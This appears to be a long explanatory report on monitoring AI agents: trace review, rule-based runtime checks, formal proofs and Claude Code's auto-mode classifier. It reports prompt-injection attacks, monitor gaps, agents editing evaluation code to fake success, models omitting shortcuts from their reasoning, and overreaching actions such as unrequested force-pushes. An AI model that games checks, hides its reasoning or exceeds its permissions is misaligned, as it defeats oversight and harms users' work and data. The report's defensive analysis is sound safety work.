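Some of the defects can be detected only by reading more than one message. In one conversation, the customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent's last reply may sound polite, so the reader has to compare the allergy with the items already in the cart to see the danger.

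Operators can detect a disconnected check by regularly sending a conversation with a known defect through the whole system to see whether an alarm goes off. The same test would catch an alarm that stopped working because someone renamed an attribute.

### A gain of nine points

Reading traces can also reveal that a higher score is misleading. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic, was about to tell the company's researchers that a newer model had scored nine points higher than its predecessor on a data analysis test. The traces showed that the newer model tended to add a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows returned. This is a sensible habit, but here it happened to avoid a defect in the test software. When Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

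Arize sells software for recording and evaluating agents, so it has an interest in such stories, and it doesn't say how many of the nine points remained. The story is plausible, though, and an automated search could easily miss this kind of fault. There is nothing wrong with LIMIT clauses, so nobody would have written a rule against them. A program could have listed the differences between the two models' queries, but it took someone who knew the test software to see why the LIMIT clause mattered.

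This kind of reading needn't take long. If a test has 100 tasks, a gain of nine points can come from as few as nine tasks that the newer model passed and the older one failed. A person can then review the whole apparent improvement by comparing the two traces for each of those tasks. Software that shows the two runs side by side and marks the first step where they differ, as Arize suggests, would make this faster.

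### What a trace leaves out

The trace of Mei Davis's return shows that the agent called the return tool. It doesn't show that the person typing was Davis, or who at the shop allowed the agent to process returns without a clerk. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what influenced an action and what supports it. For instance, a false entry in an agent's memory can cause a refund without justifying it.

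A shop can record more, such as the result of the identity check, the version of the policy in force and the name of any employee who approved the refund. These records help a later investigation a great deal, but even a company that keeps every log the law requires may have to argue about whether that employee had authority to approve the refund.

A trace also omits anything the recorder did not capture. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, a company that runs models for others, had replaced the DeepSeek R1 model with a newer version under the same name. Traces from before and after the change would list the same model name. They also warn that some agents hit a provider's usage limit and fail without reporting it, which makes the run look like a wrong answer. A coding agent's trace may contain the command it ran but not everything the command did to the machine.

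A person or an agent may also have altered the record. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing agents and found that few report a way to detect later changes to a trace. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents changed the evaluation code to report success, and an agent that can do this might also be able to edit a log on the same machine. Operators should therefore send the trace to a system that the agent can't write to, preferably during the run.

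Many traces include the model's written reasoning, which can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it, but this record is incomplete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out the steps and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. Google reported in October 2026 that it had accidentally penalised a model during training for shortcuts that appeared in its reasoning. The model then wrote about shortcuts less often, but it also failed to mention a larger share of the shortcuts it took.

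An operator who sees an agent write that it will skip a customer's identity check has a strong reason to read the rest of the run. Even without such a statement, the operator has to look for the tool call that performs the check.

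## Written rules checked before a tool call runs

If an operator knows in advance that large refunds need an identity check, a program can look for that check when the agent proposes a large refund and block the refund if it finds none. The operator then doesn't have to search finished traces for missing checks. This policy check is deterministic, meaning that the same rule and the same events always give the same verdict. However, somebody has to write the rule exactly, and the program needs a reliable record of what has happened so far.

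### A refund rule in three forms

Suppose a shop has the following rule: a refund above $100 requires an earlier identity check and an earlier approval for the same customer. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, expresses it like this:

□ ∀c ∀a [ refund(c, a) ∧ a > 100 → ◆ identity_checked(c) ∧ ◆ approved(c) ]

The square means "at every point in the run", and the diamond means "now or at some earlier point". The rest reads: for every customer c and amount a, if the agent refunds a to c and a is more than 100, then c has passed an identity check and somebody has approved a refund for c. A program can enforce the rule by keeping two lists:

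```
checked  = empty list
approved = empty list

when customer c passes an identity check:  add c to checked
when an employee approves a refund for c:  add c to approved

when the agent proposes refund(c, amount):
    if amount > 100 and c is not in checked:   block ("no identity check")
    if amount > 100 and c is not in approved:  block ("no approval")
    otherwise:                                 run the refund
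```

Here are two short traces:

| Step | Permitted trace | Forbidden trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Davis passes the identity check | Davis passes the identity check |
| 2 | Employee approves a refund for Davis | Employee approves a refund for Rossi |
| 3 | Agent proposes $140 for Davis: runs | Agent proposes $140 for Davis: blocked, "no approval" |

Both traces contain the same kinds of events in the same order. A program that checked for any earlier approval, without comparing the names, would allow both refunds.

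The checks must not depend on the agent's own account of events. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks, takes its facts only from real tool results and the user's messages. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which has rules for a retail shop, requires the customer to confirm the action on a separate trusted screen, then allows the call once.

### Replaying recorded attacks

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied rules of this type to recorded runs from existing security benchmarks. They didn't run any agents, so their results show which actions the rules would have flagged, but not what an agent would have done after being blocked.

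One of Kekatos and colleagues' datasets comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), which has 97 tasks and 629 security tests in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. The tests use prompt injection, where an attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email. For example, an agent that opens its inbox to pay a bill might find a message telling it to send money to somebody else. Code then inspects the final state to see whether the attack worked (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). Kekatos and colleagues concentrated on GPT-4o. They had 6,680 runs with an attack, which succeeded in 1,931 of them, and 123 runs without one.

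The other main dataset, *STAC* (2025), contains 483 attacks, each made up of several tool calls that are harmless by themselves except for the last. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average against the agents in the original study. STAC has no ordinary runs, so it can show how many attacks a rule catches but not how much legitimate work the rule would interrupt.

The researchers wrote five general rules. Each requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating a device.

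To apply the rules, a program turns each run into a stream of events by comparing the tool names with lists of words. One STAC run calls `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The first two calls only read data, so they produce no events. The third becomes an approval and the fourth a destructive action. The approval comes before the destructive action, so the run satisfies the rule. Another run produces only one event, an export. It is flagged by MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against rules written in temporal logic.

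Three other monitors flagged the same 347 STAC runs as MonPoly, so MonPoly almost certainly applied the rules correctly. But this agreement can't reveal errors in the event stream, because all four monitors used the same one. The list of approval words originally included "ack", for "acknowledge", which is also part of "Slack". Whenever an agent called `invite_user_to_slack`, the program recorded an approval and raised no more alarms for that run. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the false-positive rate from 31.7% to 29.3%.

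| Data | Successful attacks flagged | Ordinary runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% | none in the data |
| AgentDojo, all four settings | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking only | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel only | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came early enough to prevent the last harmful call. However, the rules barely used the history of the run. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and cannot reply to the agent, so the recordings contain no approvals, and a rule that requires approval for transfers flags every transfer. Kekatos and colleagues concede that a list of risky words would have given the same results.

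They consider the five rules good enough to select runs for human review but not to block actions. Even using the rules to select runs seems doubtful where attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, reviewers would get more than 400 false flags for every real one.

Approvals are missing from these datasets, but not from all agent runs. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the simulated customer gave explicit permission before the agent changed the database. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it can't measure how many the rules would catch.

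### Four kinds of rule

Kekatos and colleagues divide rules into four classes by the information they need. The simplest rules concern only the current call, such as a ban on any transfer above $1,000. When no approvals are recorded, the five general rules also concern only the current call.

Other rules depend on earlier events. In one pair of banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier in the transaction history. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that appears only in an email. The two runs can't be told apart by the last call alone, but a rule can flag transfers to payees missing from the account's history. This rule flagged 24% of ordinary banking runs, compared with 44% for the general rule on transfers, though both figures come from only 25 runs.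 Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Across 700 ordinary runs by many models, replacing the general rule with this one removed 75 false alarms and added none.

A rule like this is only as reliable as the history it uses, which an attacker may be able to influence. The researchers found their first version too permissive. In a stricter version, a payee counts as known only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. This change stopped the attacks they tried and left detection and false alarms unchanged. Both versions gave identical results on the original recordings, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no reason to prefer the safer one.

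Rules can also contain time limits. For example, a rule may allow an export only within 24 hours of consent. The same limit would change ◆ approved(c) in the refund rule to ◆[0, 24 h] approved(c). None of the security datasets records the time of each call, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test such rules. Their results show that MonPoly can handle time limits, but not how many real violations these rules would catch.

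The last class of rules concerns the meaning of free text, such as "the agent must not give a customer dangerous advice". A monitor can detect that the agent sent an email, who it was sent to, and which events came before it, and can search the email for a particular word. But to apply this rule it would need a fact like dangerous(message), which temporal logic cannot derive from the text. About 29% of the STAC cases depend on such judgements, as do most of the unsafe records in R-Judge, another collection the researchers tried. The five rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records in R-Judge, and also flagged 16.3% of the safe ones.

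*Sapien* (2026), another rule language for tool calls, uses a model to answer such questions and puts the answers into otherwise fixed rules. This allows more rules, but the operator then has to measure the model's errors, as with any other model grader.

### One rule for testing and blocking

Developers often write one set of rules for testing an agent and another for controlling it in use, and the two can drift apart. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use the same rules for both. After a run, a program checks all of them and computes a score:

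compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all rules)

If an identity check has weight 3 and a confirmation email has weight 1, an agent that skips only the email scores 0.75. During a run, the program adds each proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether the extended trace would definitely break a rule.

Some rules can't be enforced this way. For example, if the rule is "Every refund must be followed by a confirmation email", a check right after the refund can't determine whether the agent has broken it, because the email may be the next call. The violation becomes certain only when the run ends, so there is no call to block. The $100 rule doesn't have this problem, since everything it requires must happen before the refund.

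Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 invented procedures, using arithmetic tools with meaningless names such as `tool_a`. When the program blocked violations and sent a warning, average compliance rose for five models and fell slightly for the two that had complied best without enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.60 to 0.87. Under a stricter setting that ended the run after repeated violations, three models complied less than with no enforcement because they had no chance to recover.

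Higher compliance did not always mean more correct answers in this test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but had a compliance score of only 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B had a compliance score of 0.87 and was right in 43.3% of runs. A program generated the rules from a single reference run of each task, so an agent could lose points even for doing steps in a different, harmless order. A shop that enforced such rules would block valid work, so it has to decide which steps depend on each other, as a refund depends on the identity check.

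Elkoussy and Perez also used the compliance score, together with the correctness of the answers, to train a small model, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. After this training, a high compliance score is weaker evidence of good behaviour in general, because the model was trained to raise that score.

### What a proof covers

For a coding agent, the program first has to find out what a proposed command would do, which isn't always clear from the text of a command like `make clean && make`. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), developed largely at Google DeepMind and Google, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's requests to the operating system and holds back its network traffic. It then infers simple actions from this record, such as "copy" or "upload". Tether applies the command's changes if the policy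 permits all of these actions and discards the changes otherwise.

Tether also gives files labels that follow the data. In one example, Tether allows an agent to upload a public report to an outside site. After the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report, Tether blocks the same upload command because the report now has the inventory's label.

The researchers wrote a policy of 24 rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that seven invariants (statements that stay true throughout a run) hold for every run the policy permits, whatever its length. One invariant is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context, the text its model can read. The proof works by induction:

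1. At the start, the context contains no secret data.
2. Only two kinds of action add data to the context: reading a local resource and receiving data from the network. The policy forbids both if the data is secret.
3. So if the context contains no secret data before a permitted action, it contains none afterwards, and the same is true after any number of actions.

No number of test runs could establish this, because a longer run is always possible. A language model wrote the proofs, but the researchers don't have to trust it because Lean checks every step.

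On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and 4.7% of the harmless runs (74 of 1,590). Claude Code's auto mode, which relies on a model's judgement, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs.

Tether's perfect detection rate applies only to attacks whose actions it can follow, which excludes most background processes and database queries. It also excludes attacks that can be recognised only by understanding the content, such as a malicious change to a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require this kind of understanding. They refined the policy by repeatedly testing it on benchmark runs, so its error rates may be higher on new tasks.

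Of the 74 false alarms, 57 were not clearly mistakes. In those cases, the agent had edited a protected file or contacted an outside site although the task didn't call for it. An operator who wanted the rules followed strictly might want those actions blocked.

The proof covers the rules and the simplified actions, but it doesn't guarantee that Tether infers those actions correctly from what a command does. When the researchers had an agent attack an early version, 40% of the attacks succeeded because of gaps in how commands were recorded. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded, though the test included only ten tasks. The proof could not have revealed those gaps, because the policy can only be applied to recorded actions.

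A proof also doesn't show that the rule is the right one. The shop could prove that its agent never refunds more than $100 without an identity check and an approval for the same customer. Under that rule, an employee's approval of a $120 refund in March would still permit a $5,000 refund in November. If the shop meant each approval to cover one refund, the rule is wrong even though the proof is correct. *NOMOS* makes each confirmation valid only once, and Kekatos and colleagues propose tying an approval to the exact payee and amount. The shop could then prove that its agent follows a corrected rule, but someone would first have to notice the mistake.

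### A model that tracks the procedure

A check that runs only when an agent changes a database may come too late to correct an earlier mistake. In telecom support, an agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and verify the result, often without changing the database. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) therefore checks throughout the conversation whether the agent is following the procedure.

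They had GPT 5.4 turn each written policy into a graph of steps and decisions, then compared the graphs with the policies by hand. Each time the customer writes, a separate model reads the conversation, determines which steps are complete and gives the agent its next step. Ordinary code stores the current position in the graph. The system accepts the customer's wishes as soon as they are stated, but it accepts facts such as eligibility for a refund only if a tool result confirms them.

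Kang and colleagues tested the system on τ²-bench with GPT 5.4 as both agent and guide. They compared it with an unguided agent and with PolicyGuard, an earlier system of theirs in which a model reviews each proposed database change. The figures are pass^4 (success in all four runs of a task):

| Domain | No guide | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
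| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The small retail gain could be chance. PolicyGuide helped much more in telecom, probably because 54% of the telecom policy's requirements prescribe an order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two domains. For simple prohibitions, checking the proposed change may be enough. On airline tasks where the agent had to refuse a change, PolicyGuard reached 100% and PolicyGuide 91.7%.

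The agent seems to need a separate guide, not just a better description of the procedure. When Kang and colleagues removed the guide and put the graph into the agent's own instructions, pass^4 on 40 retail tasks fell from 57.5% to 35.0%. The full system reached 72.5%.

Agents still make many errors with PolicyGuide. In an audit of 160 telecom runs, 56.2% reached the correct result and followed every required step, up from 17.5% without guidance. Unlike Tether, PolicyGuide gives advice that the agent can ignore. The guiding model can also misjudge whether a step is complete. It costs about $0.40 per conversation, while MonPoly can check tens of thousands of events a second. A shop could use a guide to lead the agent through the steps and a fixed rule to block any large refund that hasn't been approved.

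### Actions that never reach the check

A policy check governs only the actions that pass through it. For example, a correct rule in the agent's refund tool has no effect on a refund that reaches the payment system by another route. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) developed a way to measure how much of an agent's activity a check covers in *guardscope*.

They listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight places where an operator can put a check, and worked out which routes a check in each place should cover. They then ran a fixed series of 15 actions on real systems, without a language model, so that every run was the same. For each action, they compared the check's decision log with an independent record from the kernel, the core of the operating system. If the kernel recorded the action but the check's log had no decision for it, the action had gone unchecked.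 Before each run, the check had to refuse a test action and log the refusal, because a check that had failed to start would otherwise have looked like one with poor coverage.

In one set-up, the agent's own permission system and a second check in front of its tools together covered every tool call in a series of 15 actions. The eight actions that were not tool calls took effect without either check evaluating them. Adding a second check gave the operator more information about some actions but didn't widen the coverage. The researchers chose the 15 actions, so the results don't show how much real activity goes unchecked. The experiments used only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis alone.

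Toyoda and colleagues stress that a checked action hasn't necessarily been decided correctly. A check with a badly written rule can have full coverage and still allow every harmful action. An operator needs to measure both coverage and correctness, and could start by comparing the policy log with the payment company's records. If the company lists 412 refunds for a day and the log has decisions for only 409 of them, somebody should find out where the other three came from.

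### Writing rules, settling conflicts and granting exceptions

With these systems, people work on the policy rather than on individual actions. According to Sistla and colleagues, the security community needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, which controls what programs on a Linux computer may do. Language models can now draft policies, but people still have to compare the drafts with what the organisation wants. *NOMOS* makes this easier by storing the original policy sentence with each rule and showing it whenever the rule blocks a call. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) also requires each refusal to include the rule and the evidence, because the person who accepts or overrides the refusal becomes responsible for the result.

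A program can find some contradictions between rules, but it has no basis for deciding which rule should take precedence. Often the policy itself is unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents disagree about whether upgrading the cabin first allows changes to a flight that otherwise couldn't be changed, which is the loophole Claude Opus 4.5 found. The corrections in τ³-bench resolve this for individual tasks but leave the ambiguous clause in place, so the same disagreement can arise in new tasks. Real policies are probably even less clear than those in most benchmarks. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark based on a real retailer's policy, notes that earlier benchmarks used short, simplified texts written to be clear.

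Turning such a clause into a rule forces somebody to choose an interpretation. This is useful if the programmer takes the question to the person in charge of the policy. If the programmer picks the reading easier to code, the shop may not learn of the choice until a customer complains.

Even a clear rule will sometimes block an action that the shop would want. A customer who has lost access to an old email account may fail the identity check, although an employee can confirm who they are by other means. The shop can let certain employees grant an exception and record it as an event with the customer, the amount and an expiry date, so that the program permits only that refund. It also has to decide what happens while the customer waits. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent halfway through a series of changes can do harm, for example if it has cancelled the old order but not placed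 the new one. If employees keep granting the same exception, the shop should probably change the rule.

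## Claude Code's auto mode: a classifier in place of permission prompts

A rule can require approval before an agent deletes something, but this offers little protection if the person approving doesn't read the request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before most commands and file changes. Since March 2026 it has also offered an auto mode, in which a second language model, the classifier, decides whether to allow these actions.

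### Approval by habit

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive. Anthropic compares this with the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of those, so they don't agree to everything.

The comparison is not quite fair, because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to improve it. The user selects "No, keep planning" and then says what to change, so many of the 39% are probably revisions rather than refusals of something dangerous. Plans are also easier to judge because they describe the work as a whole, while a permission prompt interrupts the work to show a single command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble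 with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not its effects.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering the same kind of prompt repeatedly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, can affect even the first prompt. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so permission systems shouldn't treat them as a stable preference.

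In the survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% versus 43%), and differences in how much they used agents did not explain the gap.

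According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. For these users, the alternative to a classifier is often no review.

### From tool call to verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes how the system handles each tool call:

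1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run immediately. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

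The classifier works in two stages. A quick check outputs only "block" or "allow" and is biased towards blocking. If it outputs "block", the model processes the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the quick check, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server and then proposes to delete those that match a pattern. The classifier should block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

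The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. With explanations included, an agent could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Tool results can contain prompt injections, so a separate program scans them and warns the agent about suspicious text. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the explanations and results, it did worse on the company's test of overreaching actions. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

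If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a query or made it up, because the results are hidden from the classifier.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation adds that Claude Code denies an action if the classifier returns no verdict. The classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But Claude Code shortens long conversations and may drop the message that set the limit, so a user who needs a guarantee can write a fixed rule instead.

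### Nine misses in 52

Anthropic published results for three sets of data in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Data | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

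The quick check flagged about 850 of the 10,000 real calls, and the reasoning stage cleared all but about 40. The reasoning stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the quick check had flagged, and these made up more than half of the misses among the 52 overreaching actions.

At these rates, in the earlier example of an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day, ten of them harmful, the classifier would block about eight of the harmful calls and let about two through. It would also block about 40 harmless calls. Nobody would have to read most of the 48 blocks, because the agent tries another route by itself.

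The 17% figure is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses. One way to find the plausible range is to ask which true miss rates p would make nine misses in 52 unsurprising. The expected number of misses is 52p, with a standard deviation of √(52 × p × (1 − p)). A 95% interval contains every p for which nine is within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number:

- If p = 9.4%, the expected number is 4.9 and the standard deviation 2.1, so nine is just under 1.96 standard deviations too high.
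- If p = 29.7%, the expected number is 15.4 and the standard deviation 3.3, so nine is just under 1.96 standard deviations too low.

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and this range accounts only for sampling error. Anthropic took the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The company also used these cases to tune the quick check and to compare options for what the classifier should see, so the miss rate on new cases may be higher.

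In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent proposed a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. The classifier treated the user's request as permission. In other cases, it gave too much weight to the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

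Whether agents overreach also depends heavily on how clearly the user states what is allowed. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), removing the statement of consent from otherwise matching tasks raised Claude Code's overreach rate from 0.0% to 17.1%.

The documentation now sets a stricter standard for consent. Saying "You can force-push" doesn't lift a block, because the user must also name the branch, and an approval normally covers only one action. This targets the kind of miss that Anthropic described. It will also block some actions that users wanted but requested casually, so Anthropic would need to measure both error rates again on new cases.

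### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

For its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

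| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught six of the 116 commands it missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

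The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason the testers approved so many dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% even at the start. Some may have trusted the agent, not understood the command, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

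That last possibility makes it hard to apply the result to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, while a developer has a much better reason to stop a command that would delete last week's work. The human baseline can also vary widely. In Yan's experiment, the participants who reviewed every action by hand blocked about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the testers' rate. They weren't software professionals, but they read descriptions in plain language and had only 18 decisions to make.

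Yan also tested a mixed design in which a model approved the actions it considered safe and sent the rest to a person. The model sent ten of the 18 actions for review, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants in this group approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among those who reviewed everything. In this case, people weren't more careful when they saw fewer prompts, even though most of those prompts were for real overreach.

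The planted commands don't test the classifier's main weakness either. They were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the misses in March came from misreading what the user had agreed to. The study also needs to count the harmless commands each side blocked, since a classifier that refused everything would score 100%. Auto mode is unlikely to have come close to that, because Anthropic found in March that it blocked only 0.4% of harmless commands, but that figure comes from a different set of commands and an earlier version.

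The result is good evidence that a classifier beats a person who clicks through prompts without much thought. This is a weak standard, though it may be a realistic one. In March, Anthropic also applied a higher standard, writing that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. Anthropic could compare the classifier with a careful reviewer by asking volunteers to let the company change an occasional prompt while they work on their own projects.

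### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, only from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

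Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was also higher in manual sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison has an advantage over the tester study because the users were doing their own work. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so the result could change if the monitoring flagged sessions in one mode more readily. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of flagged sessions and total sessions for each mode.

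Users also chose their mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because more of them involve production systems.

The grading model may also make some of the same mistakes as the classifier. If the classifier allows a force-push because it misreads "Clean up the PR" as consent, the grader may misread it too and record that the user asked for the force-push. The auto-mode figure would then not count that harm. People could check for this by grading a sample of the sessions themselves.

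At least one difference biases the published comparison against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If auto-mode sessions contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong, and a comparison per action would favour auto mode more than the published one does. It is hard to say whether this outweighs the other problems. The figures make it unlikely that auto mode was causing many serious accidents, but they don't show that it cut serious harm by more than half.

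### Tests by outsiders

Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer sessions, so outside tests matter. It arranged two itself. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising the shared examples.

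Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But with the permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so nearly all of the resistance in this test came from the models themselves. Auto-review, a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, made a bigger difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

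Willison accepts that people who have to confirm every step won't stay careful, but points out that auto mode still allowed 11% of the planted commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later in August a security researcher made a small number of attempts to get past auto mode, and most succeeded. The Trajectory Labs scenarios were designed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who adapts to the current system will probably do better.

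*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not, and assessed 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. One reason is that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never examined. Among the actions it did examine, it let through 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

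Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. In the comparison with Tether, auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks, which shows how much its miss rate depends on the test. Ji and colleagues' result also casts doubt on the reason for letting project edits through, because restoring a file with version control doesn't undo what a deployment tool has already done with it. Anthropic has since changed the system so that the classifier checks edits to certain protected files and blocks some changes to deployment settings when the agent commits them.

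Like other checks that judge commands by their text, a classifier has difficulty with `make clean`. In *Shall We Approve?*, 62.7% of tasks ended in harm under auto mode when the harmful code was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. The share fell to 6.9% when the researchers replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which tries out each command first, as Tether does, and reports what changed. On a broader set of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The agent and the model that judged the commands both came from other companies, so these figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it. But auto mode and Caper were tested with the same models, which suggests that much of the improvement came from seeing what the commands did.

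Trial runs also have limits. Emails and payments can't be undone, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial run, and harmful code may behave differently when it detects a test. For ordinary file operations, though, a classifier given a list of the files a command had deleted would have to infer much less about the command's effects.

### The default by December 2026

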